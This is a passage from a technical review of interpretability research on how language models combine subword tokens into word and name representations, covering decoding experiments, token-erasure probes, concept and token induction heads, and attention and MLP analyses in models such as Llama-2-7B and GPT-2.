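Parts of words can be decodable too. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repetition test to them as well as to whole words, in fourteen languages and mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The state at "ay" yields "Lay" after the first layer, and the state at "la" yields "Layla" after the fifth. They found that such prefixes tend to become decodable before the full word, and conclude that the inner lexicon isn't simply divided into words and non-words. This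 also qualifies the 61% result above, because a state in the middle of a word may represent a larger unit than its own token even if it doesn't look like the end of a word.

### Words that fail and the decline after layer 7

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words that never decode may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. Differences between kinds of text support this. When given a prompt containing only copies of the inserted state, Llama-2-7B repeated about 73% of the multi-token words tested from WikiText-103, 58% from biomedical abstracts and 16% from the Arabic Wikipedia. The Arabic words each occurred at least 50 times in the test text, so they were common in Arabic.

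But a word can also fail to decode because of the readout. The model has to recognize the inserted vector and then spell the word token by token, and it could succeed at the first step but fail at the second. Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for facts about X to check whether a model has identified a name. Such a prompt would help show which step failed. If the model described the word correctly but misspelled it, the failure would be in the spelling step.

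The decline in later layers is also ambiguous. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that it happens because the state shifts from the current word towards the next token. This may well explain the drop after layer 15 in the split-word test, but it explains the repetition test's decline after layer 7 less convincingly. If states stopped representing the current word that early, split words shouldn't keep getting easier to retrieve for another eight layers. The two tests use different words, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that part of the early decline comes from inserting the states at the input. The first layers normally receive plain embeddings, so they may handle a state from layer 12 badly because it contains a good deal of context.

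### Decoding names

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that models do not generally store a whole name at its last token. This seems to contradict the idea that a word is stored there.

The experiments used named entities, such as people, places and organizations, from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news sentences. In the test set, 87% of the names had two or more tokens, and the median length was three. The experiments covered five models from the Pythia family (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and three from Microsoft's Phi family.

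Like the repetition test, their method inserts the last token's state $z^l$ at the input, but a trained vector replaces the written instruction. This task vector $\theta_l$ follows the state and prompts the model to write the name. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $\theta_l$, with a separate vector for each layer, to make the correct names as probable as possible:

$$\theta_l = \underset{\theta}{\arg\max} \sum_{\text{names}} \log p(\text{name} \mid z^l, \theta)$$

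In Phi-2, $\theta_l$ has 2,560 entries and is the same for every name. The training data contains 7,820 different names, and a single vector of that size could hardly store them, so most of the information that distinguishes the names must come from $z^l$ or from the model's own knowledge.

Morand and colleagues ran this with and without the source text in front of the state. As a control, they trained new task vectors to reproduce random three-token sequences from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word. These are the best results for Phi-2, counting only exact matches:

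| | State alone | State plus source text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | about 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

The low scores for random sequences show that a last-token state doesn't simply store whatever tokens came before it. When the source text is available, the model only has to find the right place and copy from it. It does this very well for names but badly for arbitrary sequences, which suggests it treats a name as a unit with a beginning and an end.

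How often a name occurred in the Pile, a large public training corpus, mattered more for decoding it than how many tokens it had, although the two are correlated. Lack of space doesn't explain the failures, because Morand and colleagues could optimize a blank vector until the model generated almost any chosen name from it, within reasonable length limits. They conclude that models could store a rare name in one hidden state but typically don't when attention can retrieve its tokens from the text.

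Decoding was more accurate from the average of the states of all the tokens in a name than from the last token's state alone. At the embedding layer, where no token contains information about its neighbours, averaging raised exact matches from 33% to 51%. Averaging loses the order of the tokens, and the model sometimes put them back in the wrong order, turning "ITALY" into "YALIT". The last token's state in the middle layers reached 64%, so it contains more than an unordered mix of token embeddings.

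Passing the state through a trained linear layer also improved the spelling, but both this step and averaging made it harder to map a landmark to its country linearly. So the best representation for recovering a name's letters is not the best for recovering what the model knows about the thing named.

### Whether the two results conflict

Kaplan and colleagues decoded 64% of multi-token words from the best layers of Llama-2-7B, and Morand and colleagues decoded up to 65% of names without context. The first result was used as evidence for an inner lexicon, and the second as evidence against the assumption that the last token contains the full name. Yet both studies left about a third of cases undecoded even at the best layer. The results conflict only if someone claims that every word or name is fully represented at its last token, and Kaplan and colleagues don't claim this.

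The 93% figure shows that the state and the text together are enough to identify which name to copy. This could take much less information than spelling the name. For "Mandelbrot", which the Pythia tokenizer splits into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", the state at "t" might only mark the end of a particular surname, while the model uses attention to get the letters from the text. Experiments that separate the state from its text can't detect this arrangement, and it may be enough for most of what a model does with a rare name.

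The frequency effect is consistent with both accounts. The real words that the word–nonword probe missed were often rare. Llama-2-7B recovered 93.2% of artificially split words in at least one layer, and those words all had tokens of their own, as mostly frequent words do. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 77.4% for natural multi-token words, because both the words and the readouts differ.

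The methods seem to give conflicting results about which layers can be decoded well. The written prompt worked best with states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7B's 32, whereas a trained vector for layer 20 of Phi-2, which also has 32 layers, decoded 64% of names. The models differ, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that the early decline in Llama-2-7B partly reflects how well the prompt suits each layer. Running both prompts on the same states, with words grouped by frequency and token count, would settle much of the question.

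Exact matching also treats all errors alike. Morand and colleagues list failures from Phi-2 that differ a great deal in what they imply:

| Original | Decoded | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | Another name for the same city |
| IGLS | GLIS | Right letters, wrong order |
| M. Waugh | J. Waugh | Right surname, wrong initial |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | A different Italian name |

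"Yangon" is arguably better evidence of a concept than a correct spelling would be, because it identifies the city without reproducing the original letters. "Carlo Mazzone" suggests that the state or the readout preserved the type of name but not the individual. Scoring both outputs as zero treats an imprecise word the same as a missing one.

### The Entity Lens

Once trained, the task vectors can decode the state at any position, including positions that don't end a name. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. They applied it to Phi-2 with the input "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The state at "Lights" decoded to "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. The state at "landmark" decoded to "iconic landmark" in the earlier layers and "Eiffel Tower" at layer 32, the last.

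The output "Paris" at "Lights" could well be the concept the model has identified, since the text up to that point describes Paris. But the final state at "landmark" is used to predict the next token, so "Eiffel Tower" there may be a prediction rather than the model's interpretation of "landmark". One position earlier, at "iconic", the output at layer 32 was "Eiffel Tower's iconic" and the ordinary logit lens gave "E", which suggests that the model was predicting the tower's name there.

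The lens also tends to produce names from vectors that don't encode one. Applied to the bare embeddings of the same sentence, it turned "The" into "U.S. News & World Report" and "of" into "the United States of America". These embeddings contain no context, and the task vectors were trained only on names, so the output reflects that training.

The problem is more serious when the decoder has access to the source text. For the sentence "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the lens decodes "latter" as "Mandelbrot", which Morand and colleagues cite as a correct association. But it also gives "Mandelbrot" for the bare embeddings of "meet", the comma, "the" and "tells". The decoder can find the name in the text whatever the inserted state contains. The embedding row is a useful baseline for any such display, and only outputs that differ from it deserve attention.

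### Words spelled one character at a time

Splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts" keeps part of the usual tokenization. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed all of it by feeding models one character per token. They then checked whether the hidden states contained the tokens the tokenizer would normally have produced. These tokens are words or parts of words with their own vocabulary entries, so the test extends the split-word experiment rather than the one on natural multi-token words.

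At each layer they compared every character's state with the input embeddings and kept the five best matches. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of distinct normal tokens in the text and $\mathcal{P}^{(l)}$ is the set of all matches at layer $l$, the recovery score is

$$R^{(l)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(l)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

They compared this score with accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were:

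| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with characters (points) | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

All three models are instruction-tuned. Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers and kept them throughout. Llama recovered only about a quarter early on, and the rest in its middle and late layers. Qwen had the lowest peak recovery score but lost the least accuracy, so a model's peak score doesn't predict how well it handles characters. Within a model family, though, stronger recovery in the early layers went with smaller losses. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 24.5 points, while the 7B model lost 2.3.

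The score is lenient because a token counts as recovered if it appears at any position. A character at the end of one word might match the next word only because the model predicts that word. This matters especially for Gemma 2, which uses tied embeddings. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis and counted a match only if it appeared at one of the token's own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the patterns across layers stayed the same.

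To test whether models use the recovered tokens, they removed them. For each normal token $t$ with output embedding $w_t$, they changed the state at each of its characters:

$$h_j^{(l)} \leftarrow h_j^{(l)} - \langle h_j^{(l)}, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this deletes exactly the part of the state that points in the token's direction. Yang and colleagues applied it from a chosen layer through the last. Starting early reduced accuracy substantially, but starting late had little effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the small share of tokens recovered early was enough to reduce accuracy sharply.

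This goes further than a readout because the removal changed the models' answers. But starting earlier also means intervening in more layers, so some of the difference between early and late starts is to be expected. Removing the directions of unrelated tokens over the same layers would show how much. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output matrices. The intervention deletes a direction from the output matrix, but the recovery score uses the input matrix, so the deleted direction is not the one that identified the token.

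Yang and colleagues next blocked only the attention among the characters of each token. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores in all three models. Accuracy also dropped much more when blocking started early than when it started late. These results agree with the evidence from ordinary subwords that early attention gathers the parts of a word.

In one example, a model given a question about the capital of France, split into single characters, assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention only among the letters of "France" reduced this to 0.18, followed by "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The top answers were still capitals, but the model had mostly lost the information about which country the question named.

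### When the model's expectations supply the answer

A model prompted to describe a hidden state in words may guess instead of using the information in the state. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. They took the state of "broccoli" from a sentence describing broccoli as purple and inserted it into a question asking whether the colour of X was green or purple. The models often chose green, the usual colour of broccoli.

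The test mainly measured how often the answers of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched the source sentence. The share of matching answers was on average 18.84% lower for objects where the model clearly favoured one colour than for objects where it favoured none, with drops from 11.84% to 28.47% across models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the bias was more likely when the favoured colour occurred more often with the object in a sample of text similar to training data.

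Gong and colleagues propose a correction that uses a second prompt with no inserted state. This prompt, $T^*$, contains the ordinary word "broccoli" where the patched prompt $T$ has the state. Its logits $\ell(y \mid T^*)$ show what the model would answer from general knowledge, and the method subtracts them:

$$p(y \mid T) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid T) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid T^*)\big]$$

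A larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger correction. In the version that feeds the same corrected output back into both prompts, the share of correct colours rose from 23.4% to 56.4% in Llama-3-8B and from 48.2% to 73.5% in Qwen3-4B. These gains probably overstate the improvement. The correct answer in these tests was always the option the model favoured less, so any method that penalized the favoured option would score better, even if it ignored the state. Adding sentences about green broccoli would reveal this, because such a method would get them wrong.

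These experiments concern attributes of objects, but word decoding faces the same risk. "Appiness" has few plausible beginnings, so a model that receives only this fragment might write "happiness" or "unhappiness" without any trace of the earlier tokens. Morand and colleagues decoded 33% of names from the last token's bare embedding. One-token names can account for at most 13 of those percentage points, so the model must have completed at least a fifth of all the names from their final token alone. Guessing may also contribute to the frequency effect, because common names are easier to complete from partial information than rare ones.

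The unpatched prompt of Gong and colleagues can't be used directly here, because putting the word itself into a repetition prompt gives away the answer. The closest equivalent is to feed the last subword to the model alone, decode it, and report the success rate next to the main result. In Llama-2-7B, the steep rise around layers 3 and 4 suggests that this rate would be well below 64%, because a guess based only on the last token should already work at the earliest layers. A stricter test uses pairs of words with the same ending. If a tokenizer splits "happiness" into "h" and "appiness", the word has the same last token as "unhappiness", and only a readout that responds to differences in the hidden state will return the right word for each.

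## Testing what the last token forgets about its parts

A hidden state can identify "unhappiness" without containing "un", "h" and "appiness" as separate items. Feucht and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the tokens of a known name or word become harder to recover from the hidden state at its last position. This was the opposite of their initial guess, which was that if the state at "Wars" represents the film *Star Wars*, it could hold some trace of "Star". They call the effect token erasure and interpret it as a sign of the process that turns tokens into words.

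### Probing for neighbouring tokens

Each of their probes is a linear map from a hidden state to a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

Each probe takes the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ and predicts the token at position $t+i$. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". At "rolling", the probe for $i=0$ should predict "rolling", the one for $i=-1$ should predict "pat", and the one for $i=1$ should predict whatever follows the word. One probe for each offset from −3 to 1 at each of 34 depths makes 170 probes per model. Feucht and colleagues trained them on 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

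They first tested the probes on CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". To make sure the model knew about the subjects, they kept only the prompts it completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers. There was no comparable drop at the other tokens in the prompts.

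Subjects of two and three tokens showed the erasure, but single-token subjects, which serve as a control, did not. At single-token subjects, the probes recovered the previous token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside the subject. We'd expect this if erasure affects only the tokens that a model joins into a unit, because the token before a single-token subject isn't part of the name.

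The same pattern appeared in 500 Wikipedia articles, both for named entities and for multi-token words. The word test covered 80,606 word endings for Llama-2-7b and 91,935 for Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues split the text into words at spaces, so some of these words probably end in a comma or a full stop.

Some decline in accuracy is normal at any position. On ordinary Pile text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens falls gradually through the layers while accuracy for the next token rises, because the model has to turn each state into a prediction of the next token. Erasure is a much faster drop in accuracy for the current and previous tokens at the ends of words and names.

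It is less clear how far erasure is confined to the last token. According to the paper's main text, earlier tokens of a subject, such as "Star", don't show the pattern. But an appendix describes a smaller drop at the first and middle tokens, so the positions may differ only in degree.

The drop does not appear to result from the probes seeing too few names in training. Feucht and colleagues counted how often each test sequence occurred in the probes' training data. The median was zero for both subjects and other sequences, and the drop remained after they removed the few frequent non-subject sequences.

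### Scoring a sequence for erasure

Feucht and colleagues then turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens, in the hope that high scores would pick out the units a model uses. Let the sequence run from position $p$ to position $q$ and contain $n$ tokens. The basic quantity is the drop in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layer 1 and layer 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}(t+i) - P_i^{(9)}(t+i)$$

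The score combines these drops:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[\sigma(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + \sigma(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

The term $\delta(q,0)$ raises the score when the last token becomes hard to recover from its own state. The sum covers the tokens one and two places before each position in the sequence. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 if the token being predicted lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it, so erasure raises the score only when the erased token is inside the sequence. The denominator is the number of terms.

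Take "patrolling" in "guards were patrolling", and suppose that "guards" and "were" are single tokens. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| State at | Token predicted | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolling | rolling | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | + | 0.70 |
| rolling | pat | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | + | 0.70 |
| rolling | were | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | − | −0.10 |
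| pat | were | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | − | −0.10 |
| pat | guards | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | − | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to 1.15, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.23. The fragment "rolling" on its own scores much lower. "Pat" is now outside the sequence, so its drop counts against the score, which becomes (0.70 − 0.70 − 0.10) / 3, or about −0.03.

In the formula, only two of the five terms for a two-token sequence concern tokens inside it. Even if both probabilities fell from 1 to 0, the score couldn't exceed 0.4 unless the preceding tokens became easier to recover between the two layers. For three tokens, the limit is 4/7, or about 0.57. Yet in Llama-2-7b, the two-token sequence "storm" scored 0.72 and the three-token sequence "lower case" scored 0.74. If these scores follow the formula as printed, a good part of each comes from better recovery of the tokens before the sequence,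 which may still mark a boundary but isn't erasure. The limit also rises with length, so dividing by the number of terms doesn't make the scores of short and long sequences comparable.

### Reading out a vocabulary

To split a document into units, the segmentation algorithm scores every run of consecutive tokens and sorts the runs from highest to lowest score. It then goes down the list and keeps each run that doesn't overlap one it has already kept. Single tokens count as runs, so the result covers the whole document. To build a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues segmented 500 documents and averaged the scores of each multi-token sequence that appeared more than once.

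In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences in Llama-2-7b were "dramatic" (split into "dram" and "atic") and "twists" ("tw" and "ists"), both plausible units. "Monk'", with its apostrophe, and ", and fast whole" scored lower.

Across all the Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. On Pile documents, that share was about 30%. For Llama-3-8b, it was only 5% on Wikipedia and 3% on the Pile. Recall, the share of the text's multi-token words and entities that the method found, was about 1.6% for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia and 0.1% or less for Llama-3-8b.

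Even the 44.9% may be too high. It is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for entities, and a name like "Kuwait", which has four tokens in Llama-2-7b, belongs to both groups and may have been counted twice.

The results also depend more on the choice of layer 9 than they should. With layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 as the endpoint, recall in Llama-2-7b fell to 0.2–0.3%, although precision was about the same or slightly better. If a word's tokens became unrecoverable by layer 9 and stayed that way, moving the endpoint to layer 13 should change little.

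Feucht and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the units a model uses, so a sequence that isn't a dictionary word could still be a unit. They suggest that the additional units of Llama-3-8b, which has a larger vocabulary, are longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" or "by per capita income". Some of the other sequences found in Llama-3-8b are hard to defend as units. In an article about an Australian swimmer, the top-scoring sequence was ". After the Games she commented" followed by an opening quotation mark. Evidence from tens of thousands of word endings supports erasure as an average effect in two Llama models, but the score based on it detects individual words poorly. Feucht and colleagues did not test larger Llama models or models from other families.

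### What a failed probe can't show

A drop in probe accuracy shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on one set of examples, can no longer extract the information. "Erasure" suggests that the information is gone, which is a stronger claim. On the paper's project page, Feucht and colleagues use the more careful wording "becomes less recoverable".

The probes had little chance to learn how whole words relate to their tokens. One probe for Llama-2-7b has about 131 million weights (4,096 entries times 32,000 tokens), but the training text had only 428,000 tokens, and most of the test sequences never appeared in it (the median number of occurrences was zero). Suppose that by layer 9 the state at "rolling" points in a direction specific to "patrolling". A probe could learn to connect that direction to "pat" only if "patrolling" appeared in its training data, because nothing about the direction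 itself indicates "pat". The result may therefore show that a model stops storing "pat" in a form shared by all words containing it, while the word's identity still determines its tokens.

The decoding experiments support this reading, because artificially split words in Llama-2-7b were easiest to identify around layer 15, well after the layers where the probes began to fail. A nonlinear probe, or a linear probe trained on every test word in other sentences, would help show whether the last token loses information about its parts or stores it in a different format.

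A model also doesn't need to keep a copy of "pat" at "rolling", since later positions can attend to "pat" directly. This direct access matters most when a model has to reproduce a word exactly.

### Two ways to copy a word

Induction heads are attention heads that help language models repeat earlier text. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and later reaches "w" again. An early layer has stored at each position which token came before. At the second "w", an induction head attends to "ax", because the token before it was "w", and raises the probability that "ax" comes next.

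This mechanism relies on the information that the probes for $i=-1$ are trained to recover. To copy "rolling" after "pat", the head has to find a position that still contains information about "pat", but the probe results suggest that this information fades at the ends of known words. Either it survives in a form the probes don't detect, or models copy known words another way.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy whole words or names. The model is named after a theory of human reading in which people either sound a word out or recognize it as a whole. Patients who lose the ability to sound words out can read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

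### Finding the two kinds of head

The scores rely on activation patching. The clean prompt consists of random tokens, a name, a line break, the same random tokens, and the first token of the name. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens in the first half, so the model has nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues take one head's output from the clean run, at the last random token before the name reappears, and insert it into the corrupted run.

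If the name has tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of the second one:

$$\text{Concept}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

In "waxwing", for example, the head acts before "w", and the score measures the rise in the probability of "ax". A head that carries only the next token, "w", should not raise that probability. The score is an average over 1,024 CounterFact subjects. The token copying score replaces the subjects' names with random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and measures the rise in $P(r_1)$, the probability of the next token.

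A head could also raise $c_2$ by copying a list of tokens without treating them as a unit. To check for this, Feucht and colleagues measured $P(r_2)$ for random sequences. In all four models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), the largest effects for random sequences were at most a third as large as those for names.

Single heads have small effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b scored 0.0011, meaning it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point, and this was about ten times the next-highest score. The case for concept heads therefore depends mainly on the effects of groups of heads.

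The heads' attention patterns fit their proposed roles. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Across all heads, the concept copying score correlates with attention to the last token of a name ($r=0.44$), and the token copying score with attention to the next token ($r=0.63$). Concept heads thus read from the position where the probes become worse at identifying the tokens, yet their output still helps the model produce a later token of the name. Some heads do both jobs. For example, head 2 in layer 11 ranks third for token copying but also attends to "ane".

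### Removing each route

To see what each group contributes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, such as the English translations of ten French words, and had them supply the last item. They disabled the top-ranked heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with average outputs on Pile text. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
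|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

Either the token route or the concept route is enough to copy ordinary English words. Nonsense words have no meaning to copy, so only the token route works for them. Translation changes the tokens, so it needs the concept route.

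The last finding doesn't resolve the puzzle about "rolling", because the scores count only the first token of each answer. An answer that began with "pat" but got the rest of the word wrong would still count as correct. Scoring complete words with the concept heads disabled would show whether the token route can copy the end of a known word, where information about the previous token seems to fade.

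Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, though removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also hurt nonsense copying. The main exception is Pythia-6.9b, where removing either group of heads hurt translation. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and that its two routes may be partly fused.

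Longer passages make the contrast easier to see. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b no longer copied a literary sentence exactly. It kept the sense but reordered the clauses and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. The other models' versions of the loop weren't equivalent to the original.

### Moving a meaning into another language

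If concept heads carry meaning without spelling, their output should work in any language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a prompt to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They took the outputs of the concept heads at the last position and inserted them into the model's run on another prompt, which was to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads.

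A separate group, called function vector heads, helps represent which task the model is performing. Patching these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama-2-7b write the original word in English instead of Russian. The same intervention failed to switch the output from Chinese to Italian, so its success depends on the languages. Where it works, the meaning of a word and the language the model writes it in can be changed independently.

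These interventions give stronger evidence than a probe because they change what the model writes. They support the view that the Llama models use separate routes for meaning and exact form, though the routes overlap. When Feucht and colleagues limited the test to single-token words, removing concept heads harmed translation less, and they suggest that token heads can help with meaning in such cases.

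### Concept and token subspaces

The weights of these heads can also serve as a readout. The product of a head's output matrix $O$ and value matrix $V$ determines what the head can extract from a state. Adding up the products for the top $k$ concept heads gives a single matrix, the concept lens:

$$L_{C_k} = \sum_{(l,h)\in C_k} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}$$

The same sum over token heads gives a token lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also uses the name *Concept Lens*, but for a different method that works with the J-lens.

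Feucht and colleagues applied their concept lens to "cardinals", which Llama-2-7b tokenizes as "card" and "inals", and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The hidden state at "inals" gave words related to birds, sports or Catholicism, depending on the prompt. The fragment alone has none of these meanings, so the state must combine it with "card" and the wider context.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the two lenses on analogies. They ran each word through Llama-2-7b after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", took its last-token state, and multiplied it by a lens $L$. They then checked whether

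$$L\,h_{\text{Athens}} - L\,h_{\text{Greece}} + L\,h_{\text{China}}$$

was closer to the transformed state of "Beijing" than to that of any other word in the task. The concept lens reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for the raw states. For changes of form, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing", Feucht and colleagues report about 80% with the token lens and about 30% without it. Nouns could be made plural with either lens, while the matching change in verbs worked only with the token lens.

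These figures come from a fairly easy test, because the correct answer is compared only with words from the same task, not the whole vocabulary. Choosing attention heads by type didn't always help. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, a lens built from all the heads did as well or better.

The word "subspace" is also imprecise here. Feucht and colleagues used 80 heads per lens, and the resulting matrices have full rank, so neither lens strictly discards any part of the state. Each head in Llama-2-7b can contribute a rank of at most 128, but 80 heads together can easily fill all 4,096 dimensions. When they kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, accuracy hardly changed. The useful information therefore fits into a small part of the space, but this doesn't show that the parts for meaning and spelling are separate, since two sets of 256 directions can overlap.

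The token lens can test erasure directly if it is applied to the state at "rolling" in the layers where the probes fail. It might still bring out "pat" or "rolling". If it did, a linear probe could have succeeded too, because the lens is a linear map and so is the projection onto the vocabulary, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change the ranking. The drop in accuracy would then reflect how the probes were trained.

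## Locating the layers that join the parts

Only attention can bring information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness", and the MLP then transforms the information at that position. Researchers have looked in both components for where subwords are joined. The earlier evidence comes from attention weights, vocabulary readouts and an analysis of GPT-2's weights. Busigin and Pinter later used activation patching to trace the process to particular layers and heads.

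### Attention to earlier subwords

Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 natural two-token words from Wikipedia articles and fed them to Llama-2-7B in context. In each layer they measured the average attention weight from a word's second token to its first. As a control, they measured how strongly single-token words attend to the token before them.

The split words attended to the previous token more than single-token words did in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), and less in layers 3 to 17. After that, which group attended to it more varied from layer to layer. Attention to the first subword fell by up to about 90% from its early peak. Words of three and four tokens showed a similar pattern. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the last token first collects information from the other subwords and that the model then largely ignores those subwords.

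Some attention heads seem to specialize in joining subwords. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found "subword merging heads" in the lower layers of Llama-2-7B, through which later subwords take information from earlier subwords of the same word. The search excluded heads that generally read from the previous token. The merging heads were among the most important heads in their layers when the model processed a later subword, and unimportant otherwise.

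An attention weight shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information the head passes on or whether removing the head would change how the model represents the word.

### Whole words in the MLP's output

Every MLP adds a vector to the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues applied their input-embedding readout to this vector instead of the whole state, using misspelled words such as "develoment". The vector matched the correctly spelled word in at least one layer for 70% of the words. (The paper's introduction gives 85%, but the section that reports the experiment gives 70%.) The hidden state matched in 66% of cases, usually a few layers later than the vector, so the two differ mainly in timing.

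To test whether these additions matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and found the layers whose MLP output at "ing" read as the whole word. These made up about 5% of the layers, or one or two out of 32. Setting those outputs to zero reduced the readout's success from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect. Part of this drop follows from the design, because the removed vectors pointed most clearly towards the word's input embedding, and the readout measures how closely the state matches that embedding.

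A second test avoids this problem because it scores the model's answers. The model had to name the capitals of countries whose single-token names Kaplan and colleagues had split in two:

| Country name | MLP outputs removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|---|
| One token | None | 95% |
| Two tokens | None | 88% |
| Two tokens | Random | 74% |
| Two tokens | Those that read as the country's name | 41% |

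The difference between 74% and 41% shows that the model uses the word-like outputs, not just that a readout can detect them. But MLPs also add facts to names that are already complete, so removing these outputs might do just as much damage for a single-token name like "France". Running the same test on single-token names would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting how subwords are joined.

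### GPT-2's first layer, analysed from its weights

These results all depend on which words the experimenters chose. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by analysing the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model.

The analysis is possible because the input to that layer is simple. At position $i$ it is the token's embedding $e_i$ plus a learned vector $p_i$ for the position, divided by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Before the softmax, a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

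$$s_{ij} = x_i W^{QK} x_j^\top + b^{QK} x_j^\top, \qquad x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $W^{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices and $b^{QK}$ comes from its bias terms. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them depends on both tokens but on neither position vector, apart from the scaling:

$$T^{ee}_{ij} = \frac{e_i W^{QK} e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

This is a table of affinities between all pairs of tokens. When the current token is "iens", head 7's highest affinity among 50,257 tokens is for "sap" (making "sapiens"), and its second highest is for "Al" (making "Aliens"). For "Jackson", the top matches include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Head 1 instead mostly favours tokens identical to the current one, which doesn't help to join the parts of a word.

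Kamoda and colleagues compared these affinities with the frequency of adjacent token pairs in a large web corpus. They scored each head by AUROC, which is 1 if the affinities rank the pairs that occur in text above all others and 0.5 if the ranking is random. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Frequent pairs include ordinary phrases, so the score measures a preference for tokens that occur together, whether or not they form a word.

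Two other terms depend on position. One rises steadily towards the current token and the other oscillates, and together they predict more attention to nearby tokens. In head 7, this prediction matched the attention Kamoda and colleagues measured on real text. The first layer of GPT-2 thus tends to attend to tokens that are close to the current one and likely to pair with it.

They acknowledge that a full explanation would also need a switch that turns joining off for single-token words, which don't need it, and that they haven't found one. The full decomposition requires learned position vectors and bias terms, which many newer models lack.

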